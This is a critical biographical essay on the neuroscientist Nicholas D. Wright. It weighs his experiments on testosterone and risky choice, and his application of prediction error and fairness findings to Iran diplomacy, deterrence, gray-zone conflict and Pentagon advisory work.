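# Nicholas D. Wright: from neuroscience to AI and the global order

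## Medical training and brain research at University College London

Nicholas D. Wright is a British doctor and neuroscientist who studies how people make decisions in conflict and how artificial intelligence (AI) changes politics and war. He trained in medicine at University College London (UCL), worked in hospitals as a neurology doctor, and then did brain-imaging research at UCL, where he still holds an honorary post. He moved next to nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington DC. He has since advised the US military, including the Joint Staff, the Pentagon body that supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He edited a book on AI and the global order (2019), co-edited another on humans and machines in war (2025), and wrote *Warhead* (2025), about the brain and war. This outline comes from biographical notes written by him or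 for him, such as *Nicholas Wright* from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), part of the US National Defense University.

Wright has a medical degree, a master's and a PhD in neuroscience, all from UCL, and a BSc in health policy from Imperial College London. In *Turning Point*, an interview with the journal *Nature* (Wright, 2014), he says he went straight to medical school, but his year at Imperial changed his direction. During that year he did research in Chile on how to get scientific findings into clinical practice. He came away thinking that a policy fails if it ignores culture and organisation, and that researchers have to learn to ask questions policy-makers can use.

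Near the end of his medical degree he went to lectures by Richard Layard, an economist at the London School of Economics (LSE), on what neuroscience might say about economic and social decisions. He read up on the subject and took the master's. By his account, his project used brain scans and "dispelled the hypothesis" that only one area of the brain specialises in reading. "Dispelled" is a strong word, because researchers still disagree about what the usual candidate, the visual word form area on the underside of the left hemisphere, does. *The VWFA* (2014) describes an experiment by Vogel and colleagues in which a region near this area responded most when people matched characters from an Ethiopian script, which counts against the idea that the area detects only words. But Mitchell, Fuentes-Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Word Form Area demonstrates individual and task-agnostic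 consistency but inter-individual variability*, treat the area as a text-selective region that develops as a person learns to read.

In between, he did clinical work in neurology in Oxford and London, according to both INSS and CSIS's *Nicholas Wright*, a similar note from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Neurologists treat diseases of the brain and nerves without operating, so he was never a brain surgeon. His professional qualification is membership of the Royal College of Physicians, which British doctors normally gain before they finish training in a specialty, so the INSS wording, "neurology doctor", is the safest description.

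After his postgraduate medical exams, Wright began a PhD on how people's perception of risk affects their decisions. He says this "wasn't by chance", as he hoped to apply the results to public policy. He did the PhD and then a research fellowship at UCL's brain-imaging institute, the Wellcome Trust Centre for Neuroimaging, before a year at the LSE led to the Carnegie post. This account may make his career sound more planned than it was, since he also says in the interview that he "created a narrative about my experience" when looking for a policy job.

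### What a brain scan can show

The centre mainly used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a brain-scanning method that tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of which regions are active. When nerve cells in a region become more active, extra oxygen-rich blood flows there over the next few seconds, and the scanner detects the resulting change in magnetism.

The brain scans in *Distinct encoding of risk and value in economic choice* (Wright, Symmonds and Dolan, 2013) were coarse. The researchers collected one image of the brain every 2.76 seconds, or 515 in about 24 minutes. Each measured point was 3 mm by 3 mm, in a slice 2 mm thick. A block of tissue that size holds hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, which can fire many times a second. The researchers looked for points where the signal rose and fell with some feature of the task, such as how risky the gamble on the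 screen was, and kept only clusters that passed a statistical correction for testing the whole brain at once.

fMRI can show that activity in one region goes up with risk while activity in another goes up with reward, but it can't show by itself that either region causes the choice. Activity in a region also doesn't reveal what a person feels, because most regions have several functions. Averaging across people loses information too. *Reading reshapes stimulus selectivity in the visual word form area* (2024) points out that word-selective patches sit in slightly different places in different brains, so a group average can blur them away. Wright's more persuasive UCL results come from what people did in experiments, with the scans as supporting evidence.

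### Testosterone and joint decisions

In one of those experiments, which used no scanner, Wright, Bahrami and colleagues (2012) tested whether testosterone changes how much weight people give their own opinion when they have to decide together (*Testosterone disrupts human collaboration by increasing egocentric choices*). They studied 17 pairs of women, after excluding an eighteenth pair that performed below chance. Each pair came in twice, about six days apart. Both women swallowed 80 mg of testosterone on one day and a placebo on the other, in random order, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. Testing began six to seven hours after each dose.

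In the visual task, two displays appeared one after the other, and one contained a striped patch with slightly stronger contrast. Each woman decided alone which display it was, then saw her partner's answer. If they disagreed, they discussed it for as long as they liked, and one of them, chosen at random, announced a joint answer. The researchers offered no money for correct answers because testosterone may change how people respond to rewards, which would make the result harder to interpret.

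The pills raised blood testosterone as intended, to an average of 9.3 nanomoles per litre at testing, compared with 1.1 on placebo. Women working alone saw just as well on testosterone as on placebo, but testosterone reduced the benefit of working together. The researchers scored each woman's sensitivity to contrast, and each pair's, on the same scale. Pairs outscored individuals by an average of 1.13 points on placebo and 0.54 on testosterone. For the better observer in each pair, the benefit disappeared (0.44 on placebo, −0.17 on testosterone).

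The cause seems to have been stubbornness. For each woman Wright and colleagues divided the number of joint answers in which she sided with herself by the number in which she sided with her partner. The ratio averaged 1.26 on placebo and 1.61 on testosterone. Roughly speaking, that is a move from siding with oneself 56 times in 100 to 62 times in 100. The shift is modest and people varied a lot, though it survived an analysis that compared whole pairs instead of treating 34 women as independent. One awkward detail is that a woman's blood level did not predict how egocentric she was. (Blood data were complete for only 14 pairs, so the experiment may simply have been too small to detect a link.)

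The paper gives several possible explanations for the hormone's effect. Testosterone might make people more confident in their first answer, worse at conveying how confident they are, or less open to social influence in general. The design can't separate these explanations because both partners took the same pill on the same day.

Later work has been mixed and does not settle the matter. In *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making*, Hertz, Kelly, Wright and colleagues (2016) tested the hormone oxytocin in a similar task with 45 pairs of men. They expected it to worsen joint decisions by making people defer too much, but it did not reduce the benefit of working together. The strongest reason for caution about testosterone is a trial of 1,000 men by Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*. They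 registered nine hypotheses about generosity, trust, competitiveness and risk-taking before analysing the data, and found no evidence for any of them. They also note that the earlier studies that reported such effects had between 24 and 118 participants, and that small samples make false positives more likely. The UCL experiment has the same weakness, with 34 participants.

The study by Dreber and colleagues does not refute the 2012 result, though, because it tested men playing for money and used a nasal gel that typically raises blood testosterone by 60 to 80%. The women at UCL had roughly eight times their placebo level. Two smaller trials bear more directly on the possible explanations. *Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete* reports experiments on 91 and 242 men that found no clear effect on confidence, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.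 In *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males* (2023), 192 men took either the hormone or a placebo, and those on testosterone stopped behaving more generously when someone was watching, which fits the idea of lower social influence. None of these trials repeated the joint-decision task with testosterone, so the 2012 result still rests on one careful but small experiment.

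### Gambling with gains and losses

The gambling experiments are closer to the subject of Wright's PhD and have a better replication record. They examine a central claim of prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as an account of risky choice. The claim is that people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. In 2012, Wright, Symmonds and colleagues proposed in *Approach–Avoidance Processes Contribute to Dissociable Impacts of Risk and Loss on Choice* that risk and loss affect choices separately. They reported six experiments with 143 people in total.

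In the basic version, a person sees a pie chart showing a lottery with four possible outcomes and can accept it or take a sure £6. Suppose the lottery gives equal chances of £1, £5, £8 and £12 (an invented example, but within the experiment's rules). Its average payout, or expected value (EV), is £6.50, which is 50p better than the sure option. Its risk, which the researchers measured as variance (Var), the average squared distance of the outcomes from £6.50, is 16.25. The model that best fitted people's choices gives each option a value:

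U = EV + ρ × Var

Here ρ is a person's taste for risk, which is negative for cautious people. The sure £6 has no variance, so its value is 6. Someone with ρ = −0.02 values the lottery at about 6.18 and accepts it, while someone with ρ = −0.05 values it at about 5.69 and takes the £6. In the model, ρ can differ between gains and losses, and choices are partly random because people are inconsistent.

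For the loss trials the researchers put a minus sign in front of every amount, so the choice becomes a sure loss of £6 or equal chances of losing £1, £5, £8 or £12. Across the full set, half the lotteries were better than the sure option on average and half were worse, so a person indifferent to risk would gamble about half the time. People gambled less on the loss trials, although prospect theory predicts that they would gamble more.

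The researchers then asked people to choose between two lotteries, one riskier than the other, instead of accepting or rejecting a single lottery, and the effect reversed. Different people had done the two versions, so Wright, Morris and colleagues (2013), in *Manipulating the contribution of approach-avoidance to the perturbation of economic choice*, gave both to the same 30 people and found the same reversal. The 2013 scanning study also used the two-lottery format.

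| Experiment | People | Format | Riskier choice, gains | Riskier choice, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues, 2012 | 16 | Accept or reject | 46% | 35% |
| Wright and colleagues, 2012 | 24 | Two lotteries | 34% | 50% |
| Wright and colleagues, 2013 | 30 | Accept or reject | 38% | 32% |
| Wright and colleagues, 2013 | same 30 | Two lotteries | 33% | 44% |
| Wright and colleagues, 2013 (in the scanner) | 25 | Two lotteries | 33% | 48% |

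Overall willingness to gamble hardly changed between formats, and in the group of 30, people who gambled a lot in one tended to gamble a lot in the other. But the effect of losses reversed. Even in the two-lottery format, people facing losses were on average close to indifferent to risk, whereas prospect theory predicts that they would seek it.

The proposed explanation starts from a reflex that humans share with other animals, to approach good things and back away from bad ones. A person shown one lottery full of losses can back away by rejecting it. A person who has to choose between two such lotteries can't avoid both, and the closest they can come is to choose the riskier one, which at least offers a chance of losing little. Kahneman and Tversky also had people choose between two options in their original problems, which may be why they saw more gambling with losses.

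Some of the evidence is indirect. People took longer to choose between options with losses than options with gains. In the scanner, activity in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, tracked the riskiness of the lottery. Parts of the orbitofrontal cortex and striatum, which respond to reward, were more active for gains than for losses. Activity in the anterior insula, a region that other studies link to aversion, rose when people accepted a lottery with losses. But the insula has many functions, and Wright and colleagues call fMRI data correlational.

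The 2013 follow-up varied the action itself. Seventeen people pressed a button to accept the riskier option in one block and accepted it by not pressing in another. With losses, they accepted it 35% of the time when they had to press and 47% when they didn't. With gains, the required action made no difference. A second group of 22, choosing between two lotteries, showed the same pattern. This is good causal evidence that a reluctance to approach losses affects the choice, since the money and the odds were identical in both blocks.

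It supports only half of the explanation, however. Backing away accounts for the accept-or-reject results. To explain the other format, Wright and colleagues added the conjecture that people "escape" into the riskier of two lotteries. They found one hint in its favour, which was that the effect of losses on a person in one format barely predicted their effect in the other, as one might expect if two different responses were at work. In another experiment in the same paper, 26 people did the accept-or-reject task with only gains on one day and only losses on another, and they gambled about equally. The gap appeared only when gains and losses were mixed together.

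Participants' "losses" also came only out of money the experimenters had given them, because they started the basic task with £12 and could not finish with less than nothing. The findings are about how individuals, most of them young adults, choose between pie charts for small sums.

Within those limits, the accept-or-reject result has held up. In *Other People's Money*, Vlaev, Wallace and colleagues (2017) adapted the task for 50 students at London universities, with a sure £3 and lotteries of up to £6. The students chose sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person in the room. The researchers excluded ten whose choices looked random. The other 40 again gambled more with gains than with losses, and the model estimated a wider gap when they chose for someone else. Wright and his UCL colleague Raymond Dolan were both co-authors, so the replication was not independent.

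## Applying neuroscience to nuclear policy, diplomacy and war

After his fellowship at UCL, Wright spent a year as a visiting fellow in the LSE's Department of Government, where he built contacts and planned events with policy-makers. Several jobs then came up in Washington, and he chose the Nuclear Policy Program at the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie's staff biography, *Nicholas D. Wright*, lists him as a nonresident associate, which usually means an outside contributor. By May 2016 he was a senior research fellow at the University of Birmingham's Institute for Conflict, Cooperation and Security. That month he spoke in Geneva about negotiation and in Washington about deterrence, according to the University of Birmingham's *Senior Research Fellow Dr Nicholas Wright presents his work on neuroscience*.

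Wright told *Nature* that Carnegie appealed to him because he saw a gap. In the 1970s researchers did "a lot of great work" applying psychology to nuclear strategy, but they had done much less recently. Neuroeconomics, the study of how the brain values options and chooses between them, had also produced ideas that nobody had yet applied to international relations.

Since the 1990s, political scientists such as Jack Levy and Rose McDermott had been using prospect theory to explain why states take risks, and in 2004 McDermott published an article on what neuroscience means for political science. It was much rarer for someone who had run the brain experiments himself to try to turn the results into advice for officials.

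### Prediction error

Wright set out his argument in November 2013 at a conference held by Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA), a Joint Staff office that gathers outside experts to study hard problems for US commanders. To deter an adversary or manage a crisis, Wright (2013), in *The BRAIN Initiative, Neuroscience and Implications for National Security Agenda*, argued, a government has to predict how the other side will respond to its actions. He offered three findings from neuroscience to help with this, and the one he has used most is prediction error, the difference between the outcome a person expected and the outcome that arrived:

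prediction error = outcome − expectation

People and other animals use these errors to learn. The bigger the error, the more an event changes their later decisions, so an event that goes as expected has little effect.

Suppose one government releases frozen funds that the other side values at 10 points (the numbers are invented). If the other side thought the release was 90% likely, it expected 0.9 × 10 = 9 points, so the prediction error is 1. If it thought the release was only 10% likely, it expected 1 point, so the same release produces an error of 9.

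Wright's talk doesn't say how much a given error should change someone's mind. A standard answer is the learning rule that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, in which people shift their expectation by a fixed fraction of the error. With a fraction of 0.3, the example works out like this:

| | Expected concession | Unexpected concession |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the concession | 10 | 10 |
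| Expectation before | 9 | 1 |
| Prediction error | 1 | 9 |
| Expectation after | 9.3 | 3.7 |

An unexpected concession surprises the other side less each time it is repeated, with a second prediction error of 6.3 and a third of about 4.4. Stopping a concession that the other side has come to rely on causes an error of −9, which is as big a shock as the original surprise. The side that expected the money still ends up with a higher expectation than the side that was surprised by it, so a surprise gesture is most useful between governments that expect little good of each other.

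Wright's second finding was that the brain has about three systems for making decisions. Neuroscientists usually call them Pavlovian, habitual and goal-directed, and only the goal-directed system chooses by weighing consequences. The Pavlovian system includes the reflex to approach good things and back away from bad ones, which Wright had studied in his gambling experiments. The third finding was that social motives, such as the urge to reject unfair treatment, can override material interest. *The Biology of Cooperative Decision-Making* (Wright, 2014), written for a handbook on negotiation, called for an account of decisions that combines neuroscience and biology with psychology and economics.

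### The Iran article

In November 2013 Iran and six world powers reached an interim deal on Iran's nuclear programme. Two months later Wright and Karim Sadjadpour, an Iran specialist at Carnegie, published *What Neuroscience Can Teach Us About Making a Deal With Iran* (2014) in *The Atlantic*, on how to reach a final deal. They pointed out that Iran's behaviour was puzzling, because it had lost well over $100 billion in foreign investment and oil revenue to defend a programme that could meet only 2% of its energy needs. One physicist estimated that importing enriched uranium would have cost Iran at least ten times less.

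Their explanation starts from the ultimatum game. One player receives, say, $10 and proposes a split. The other can accept it, or reject it and leave both with nothing. People reject offers of less than a quarter of the money about half the time, and activity in the insula tracks how unfair the offer is. Wright and Sadjadpour suggest that Iran was similarly refusing to be singled out, even when refusal harmed the country. They quote former Iranian negotiator Hossein Mousavian, who said the pressure "isn't worth it" in nuclear terms but that Iranians were defending their independent identity.

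This is plausible, but the puzzle depends on treating the programme as a source of electricity. If Iran's leaders wanted the option of building a bomb, they may have thought $100 billion a reasonable price. Wright and Sadjadpour acknowledge that many people read Iran's motives that way. Both explanations predict that Iran would refuse to give up enrichment, so the ultimatum game can't show which is right.

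They are more useful for explaining why both sides can feel cheated by the same offer. In one version of the game, the first players took a short quiz to "earn" the money and then made lower offers, which they may have thought fair. The second players rejected low offers as usual, which left both players with nothing. A negotiator can apply this finding without any neuroscience by asking what the other side thinks it has already earned.

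Wright and Sadjadpour draw on prediction error when they advise governments to make conciliatory gestures unexpected. In the trust game, one player invests money with another, the investment triples, and the second player decides how much to return. When cooperation breaks down over several rounds, players often repair it with an unusually generous repayment, at the risk that the other player will pocket it. Their main historical example of such a gesture is Egyptian president Anwar Sadat's 1977 address to Israel's parliament. They also cite the Twitter diplomacy of Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's new president, and his phone call with Barack Obama in September 2013.

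One of their other examples counts against their theory. In 2009 Obama sent Iran an unexpected video message and wrote two unprecedented letters to its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The theory implies that these should have had a large effect, but Iran's leaders did not reciprocate. Wright and Sadjadpour say Obama made it clear to the Iranian public that America wanted to turn the page, but Khamenei was the one who had to agree to a deal. The 2013 phone call may have been a sign of progress more than a cause of it, since American and Iranian officials had already been meeting secretly in Oman that year.

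They do warn that surprise conciliation can "go horribly awry" if the other side takes it for weakness. The formula can't predict when this will happen. It multiplies a gesture's effect, whether good or bad, so someone who knows Iran still has to judge which it will be.

Wright says American and British defence officials read the article, and the Pentagon asked him to keep briefing. Christian Jarrett, a science writer for *Wired*, published a stern response, and a Boston University blog post, *Neuroscience and the Iranian Nuclear Negotiations*, endorsed some of Jarrett's points and called the original "an exercise in headline-grabbing". Iran and the six powers reached a final agreement in July 2015, but only after long bargaining over centrifuges, inspections and sanctions, so the deal is weak evidence for or against the theory.

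### Threats and surprise attacks

The same arithmetic applies to harm. An attack adds much less psychological effect when a country is nearly certain it is coming than when nobody foresaw it. In his 2013 talk, Wright illustrated this with the bombing of London. German airships did little damage in the First World War, but the raids were so unexpected that they caused panic, and people assaulted British air officers in the street for letting them through. Between the wars, influential theorists of air power concluded that heavier bombing would make a society collapse. The Blitz in the Second World War was far more destructive, but Londoners expected it, and it had much less psychological effect than the theorists had predicted.

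By 1940 expectations had changed, but London also had shelters, a blackout, an evacuation scheme and a working air defence, any of which could have steadied people. With only two cases and this many differences between them, prediction error is one reasonable explanation among several.

Wright drew more specific conclusions for a crisis between the United States and China, for example over Taiwan. Both sides understand ships and aircraft better than they understand cyberattacks or attacks on satellites, so an attack in these newer areas should have a larger psychological effect. A response in a different area from the original attack should also have a larger effect, because people expect retaliation in kind. An American commander who answers a naval incident with a cyberattack, thinking it the milder choice, could therefore alarm Beijing more than intended.

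If that is right, a government that wants to avoid escalation should signal early and respond in kind, and one that wants to shock should do the opposite.

Warnings can also protect the side under threat. In *The Brain on War*, an interview with Thought Economics, Wright says that Britain and the United States made Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine much less surprising by announcing it beforehand. Ukraine's forces dispersed, and they pushed back Russian troops who outnumbered them twelve to one north of Kyiv. But dispersing also made the Ukrainians harder to find and hit, which would have helped regardless of how surprise affects the brain.

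### *Warhead*

Wright's book *Warhead* (2025) extends this approach from one finding to the whole brain, arguing that the brain shapes war and has been shaped by it. The book starts at the brainstem, which helps manage pain, and moves up to the frontal pole, behind the forehead, which "helps us think about our thinking" (Wright 2025, *Featured Excerpt*). *The War in Your Head*, Wright's summary for readers, describes the brain as an orchestra of models, each linking what an animal senses to actions that serve its goals. He thinks the psychologist Steven Pinker is probably right that history tends towards peace, but calls the idea "dangerously incomplete" because wars still break out and somebody has to win them.

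His main example is the fall of France in 1940. The defenders had more trained men, guns, tanks and planes than Germany, yet they lost in about six weeks. Wright says this happened because German officers had spent the years between the wars working out how to use surprise and make decisions faster than their enemy, and because the French will to fight collapsed once the Germans broke through. He blames the collapse largely on training. In the eight months of war before the offensive, the Germans trained constantly while the French "barely trained at all". He contrasts the French with George Marshall, later the top American general of the war, who redesigned infantry training around unexpected problems so that soldiers learned to cope with prediction errors.

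Much of this is sensible military history, and it helps explain why counting tanks is a poor way to predict the outcome of a war. The count of planes is a bit misleading, though, since Britain kept most of its fighters at home. It is also hard to separate a loss of will from its causes, because soldiers cut off by the enemy have good reason to give up. The larger problem is that French and German soldiers had the same kind of brain, so the outcome in 1940 must have depended on something that differed between the armies, such as training, doctrine or command. The German officers who got these right did so without neuroscience.

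Kirkus Reviews' *Warhead* (2025) called the book "gripping" and praised its extensive notes, but repeated without comment the claim that only 15 to 20% of soldiers in the Second World War fired their weapons. That figure comes from the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, and later historians have found little evidence that he collected the data for it. The Portobello Bookshop's *Warhead*, a sales page, quotes praise from the *Mail on Sunday* and from Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy. Freedman also wrote a foreword for a collection that Wright co-edited, so he is not a neutral judge. The same page wrongly calls Wright a "renowned brain surgeon".

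Wright talks a lot about nuclear weapons in interviews about the book. He told Big Think that no Western country could destroy all of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons, so the West has to influence the people who decide whether to use them. He says analysts at US Strategic Command, which plans American nuclear operations, often find insight into how humans think the most useful thing he can offer. When the interviewer asked whether deterrence theory should stop assuming that people are rational, Wright answered that "we have to put ourselves in the other's shoes", but he didn't propose a replacement theory. In *Can Brain Science Save Democracy?*, an interview by Jacobsen, he named three ways democracies could lose: a conventional war, decay at home, or any nuclear war, since tens of millions of deaths would be a defeat whatever happened to the enemy.

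### From brains to states

All of this assumes that findings about individuals carry over to governments, which they do most easily where one person decides. *Brain on the battlefield* (Wright, 2026), an extract from the book, describes Xi Jinping's brain as "a single brain that matters", because Xi has the power to order an attack on Taiwan. But neuroscience describes people in general, and Western governments want to know what Xi in particular intends. In Wright's account of Ukraine, the French and Germans had similar intelligence to the British and Americans in early 2022 but did not believe that Putin would invade. The allies disagreed about one man's intentions, and a general theory of the brain could not have settled that.

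Most decisions also involve more than one person. Prediction error depends on what someone expected, and in 2013 Khamenei, the Revolutionary Guards, Rouhani and the Iranian public presumably expected different things. Wright and Sadjadpour partly concede this when they write that bargaining within Tehran and within Washington would matter as much as bargaining between them.

In *Warhead* Wright tries to bridge the gap with what he calls an identity–culture spiral. People form identities, a shared culture makes those identities consistent, and the people in turn reshape the culture. This spiral allows humans to live in groups of millions, in which leaders emerge through dominance or prestige. It is a reasonable sketch of how nations hold together, but it relies almost entirely on culture and institutions, which historians and sociologists already study.

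Some of the best criticism appears in a book that Wright helped to edit, *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025). In a chapter on the will to fight, Aaron Frank argues that it emerges from groups and that studying soldiers one at a time can mislead. He uses a model by Joshua Epstein in which a person's readiness to act is the sum of their emotional disposition, their own assessment of the situation and the influence of the people around them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four soldiers each score 0.4 on the first two parts together and need 0.5 to advance. None would advance alone, so someone who tested them separately would predict that they would all stay put. But if each also adds 0.3 of the score of each of the other three, everyone reaches 0.76 and they all advance.

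Frank adds that improving individuals can weaken a unit, because soldiers may trust each other less if a treatment raises average ability but widens the differences between them. He also cites a 2009 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, according to which most brain measurements captured one person's responses in a laboratory, and researchers could not yet observe the brains of people doing stressful work in the field.

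Wright anticipated several of these objections in his 2013 talk, where he proposed four questions to ask before using neuroscience in policy: whether the science is secure, whether the effect appears outside the laboratory, whether it is worth a busy official's attention, and whether it adds anything to psychology. He answered the first three by saying that he used only core findings, that history supplied many examples, and that prediction error replaces several separate ideas about surprise with one. On the fourth, he argued that a claim is stronger when brain and behavioural evidence agree, and that a mechanism found in many species probably operates in both American and Chinese leaders, even though leaders are an unusually selected group.

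The last argument is the best of these, and it is fairly convincing for prediction error. The historical examples are weaker support because Wright chose them knowing how they turned out, and it is easy to decide afterwards that an event with a large effect must have been unexpected. A proper test would record what officials expect before a round of talks, then check whether surprises changed their positions more than expected events did. Neuroscience's addition to psychology here is useful but modest. Sun Tzu recommended surprise more than two thousand years ago, as Wright often mentions, and neuroscience gives a reason to believe the advice and a clearer way to state it.

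Some of the findings are also better supported than others. Many laboratories have measured prediction errors, in several species. People commonly reject unfair offers too, but the rate varies more than the Iran article implies. When Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies around 2000, the Machiguenga of Peru almost always accepted low offers. Wright told the 2013 conference that people reject unfair offers even when the stakes are many months' salary. Steffen Andersen and colleagues tested this in north-east India in 2011, with stakes worth up to 1,600 hours of work. Nearly everyone accepted at the highest stakes, which matters for Iran because the stakes there were enormous.

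Frank recommends that the US Department of Defense set criteria for replication before it pays for applications of neuroscience that could disrupt unit cohesion. He wants researchers to check promising results in larger and more varied groups and with different methods of measurement, and he expects this to require more research funding.

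## Intelligent Biology and the work for the US Department of Defense

Wright advises the US military from outside it. None of his biographical notes lists a government job, and his publicly recorded work for the military consists of reports, talks and edited books, mostly for SMA. He started in 2013 at the latest. The earliest dated example of this work is his talk at SMA's conference in November 2013, and in a January 2014 interview with *Nature* he said the Department of Defense had asked him to "continue" briefing it. This is consistent with his INSS biography, which says he has advised the Joint Staff for "over a decade".

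### How SMA uses outside experts

SMA began in 2000, according to *Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA) Program* by NSI, a contractor that does much of SMA's analysis and keeps its archive. The office belongs to J-39, a branch of the Joint Staff's Operations Directorate. Hriar Cabayan, a physicist, led it for many years. He came to the Joint Staff from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in 1997 and returned there in October 2019, according to ARPA Institute's *Hriar Cabayan*. Todd Veazie, a retired Navy captain who had commanded SEAL units, was a later director. By June 2025 Veazie had left, James Krakar was acting director and Rich Butler, a retired Army colonel, was about to take over, according to the programme for that month's conference, SMA's *Creating Revolutionary Advantage* (2025).

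Projects often start with a question from a military command. In June 2021, for example, US Strategic Command asked Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA) how a growing number of nuclear-armed adversaries with expanding capabilities would affect the United States. SMA then looks for people in government, universities and companies who can answer part of the question. Some write reports, and others speak at online sessions or at the annual conference.

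At the June 2025 conference, Wright joined Veazie on a panel about combining people and technology, then chaired another on China's robots and factories. Wright, Veazie and a third editor also produced the 2025 collection *Human, Machine, War*. It grew out of Strategic Multilayer Assessment (SMA) speaker events, according to SMA's *The Next US Warfighting Advantage* (2025).

SMA's sponsorship does not make a report department policy, though a cover that reads "Report for the Pentagon Joint Staff" can give that impression. Wright names SMA as the sponsor in his reports and adds that "all errors remain the author's". Some reports also carry a stamp approving them for public release, which allows anyone to read them but does not mean that the department agrees with them. Air University Press, which published both of his edited collections, normally prints a fuller notice that the opinions are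 the authors' own and not necessarily the department's.

### The company and its reports

Intelligent Biology is the British company through which Wright publishes most of this work. Companies House's *INTELLIGENT BIOLOGY LIMITED* lists him as the company's only officer, a director since 4 May 2018. His biographical notes usually call him a "consultant" there. It is reasonable to infer that he founded the company, since nobody else runs it and its best-known products are his own reports, but the list of officers doesn't show who set it up or who owns it.

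The company's website presents the reports as one series on how to influence other countries, from the gray zone to war. Wright first issued the oldest report, on the gray zone, through the University of Birmingham, and by 2019 a third version had joined the Intelligent Biology series. In 2018 he added *Mindspace*, about psychology and space operations, and a collection on AI and the global order. Two reports followed in 2021, one on protecting troops from hostile information and the other, *The Future Character of Information in Strategy*, on how strategists use information. Wright (2022) discussed how the United States can better integrate its different kinds of power.

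To plan deterrence, Strategic Command's analysts estimate what an adversary sees as the costs and benefits of acting and of holding back. In the latest paper, *Who will we—and they—be on Day 30 or Day 1000 in deterrence?*, Wright (2025) points out that such an estimate is a snapshot, and that people are bad at predicting how they will feel later. In one study, American students overestimated how happy or unhappy a football result would leave them a few days afterwards. Their predictions improved if they first described a typical day. Wright therefore advises planners to picture a typical day in a conflict of the same intensity before they judge how a new event will affect an enemy's decisions.

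Planners also can't analyse every future. If two sides take turns and each has, say, five options, ten moves produce almost ten million possible sequences. Wright suggests sampling the futures that are most likely or matter most, which is sensible, though chess players and war planners already do something similar. The football advice is easy to try, but a war cabinet is very different from a group of students, and Wright's closer example, how people coped with the Blitz, comes from history, not an experiment.

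### Defining the gray zone

Wright wrote *From Control to Influence* (2017) for US Special Operations Command. He defines gray zone activities as a state's use of one or more kinds of power for security objectives, through actions that "exceed the threshold of normal competition" but "fall below the threshold of conventional war". He accepts that the term's edges are vague and compares it to "bald", which is a useful word even though nobody can say exactly when a man becomes bald.

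Wright acknowledges in a footnote that NSI had already produced a similar definition for the same project. NSI's version covered only adversaries' actions, and only those that "cloud attribution", meaning that they make it hard to tell who is responsible. Wright dropped both conditions. His version is more even-handed because it can include American actions, and it also covers open pressure such as a trade boycott. However, it makes the category very wide and leaves out non-state armed groups, although he discusses them at length elsewhere in the report.

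Wright argues that the aim in gray zone conflict should be influence, not control, because the conflict is limited and so leaves the other side a choice. To persuade an Afghan farmer to stop growing poppy, an official has to work out how the farmer sees that option and the alternatives. Wright's checklist for doing this covers material interest, fairness, fear, identity, status, expectations, and what the person is able to do.

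He also applies prediction error to "salami slicing", in which a state changes the rules by small steps. Suppose, with invented numbers and Rescorla and Wagner's learning rule, that a state wants to move a boundary by 10 units and its rival shifts its expectation by 0.3 of each error. One big move causes an error of 10. Ten moves of 1 unit put the boundary in the same place, but the errors start at 1, 1.7 and 2.19 and reach only about 3.2. This would explain why gradual expansion is hard to resist, provided the rival reacts to surprise and doesn't keep track of the total.

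The report is more systematic than Wright's magazine articles. He and his assistants graded the evidence for each recommendation as strong, moderate, low, nil or harmful, with separate grades for influencing populations and influencing states. They gave more weight to findings that held in several disciplines, in real settings and across cultures. Some grades still look generous. Wright rates the evidence for starting from the audience's point of view as strong for states as well as populations, but his examples come mostly from marketing, aid broadcasting and a book by the political scientist Joseph Nye. He also writes that Hassan Rouhani's use of Twitter in 2013 "enabled the successful nuclear talks", which overstates its role, given the secret talks in Oman.

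### The DARPA programme

According to Wright's biographies, DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for research on new technology, used his definition of the gray zone for an AI programme. The unnamed programme is almost certainly COMPASS (Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios). DARPA (2018) announced it in March 2018 as software that would help commanders work out what an enemy intends by testing how the enemy responds to various actions.

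The best evidence comes from Roff (2018), who had no stake in the claim. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Roff quoted COMPASS's description of the gray zone as limited conflict that lies between "'normal' competition between states and what is traditionally thought of as war". Wright had used the same words in the summary of his July 2017 report. Roff doesn't mention him, but the match is too close to be a coincidence. SMA later issued a report on the programme, *Collection and Monitoring via Planning for Active Situational Scenarios (COMPASS)*, by Barlos, Skinner and colleagues, so the two offices were in contact.

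Wright's claim is therefore sound, with two qualifications. DARPA used the descriptive sentence from his summary, not his formal definition, and its public announcement described the gray zone in different words. More importantly, DARPA did not adopt his approach. According to Roff, COMPASS relied on game theory, assumed that adversaries were rational, and explicitly excluded theories about human judgement, bias and irrationality, which are the main subjects of Wright's report. Roff thought this exclusion was a mistake that could make the system miss unfamiliar strategies, and Wright would have given DARPA similar advice. The programme has since ended.

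### Cognitive defence

The July 2021 report, *Cognitive defense of the Joint Force in a digitizing world* (Wright, 2021), moves from influencing others to protecting one's own side. It examines how the US military can protect its people from hostile information without damaging American democracy. Wright wrote it for an SMA project on behalf of Air Force headquarters.

The people in question include 1.3 million active-duty personnel, about a million reserves, and their families. Wright gives an example from Ukraine in which a soldier receives a text telling him he is surrounded. Ten minutes later his family gets one saying he is dead, so they phone him. Seventeen minutes after the first text, another tells him to retreat, and artillery then hits the spot where the Russians have detected a cluster of phones. Some threats also come from inside a country. In 2020 Germany's defence minister partly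 dissolved an elite army unit after 62 kg of explosives went missing and investigators suspected 20 members of far-right extremism.

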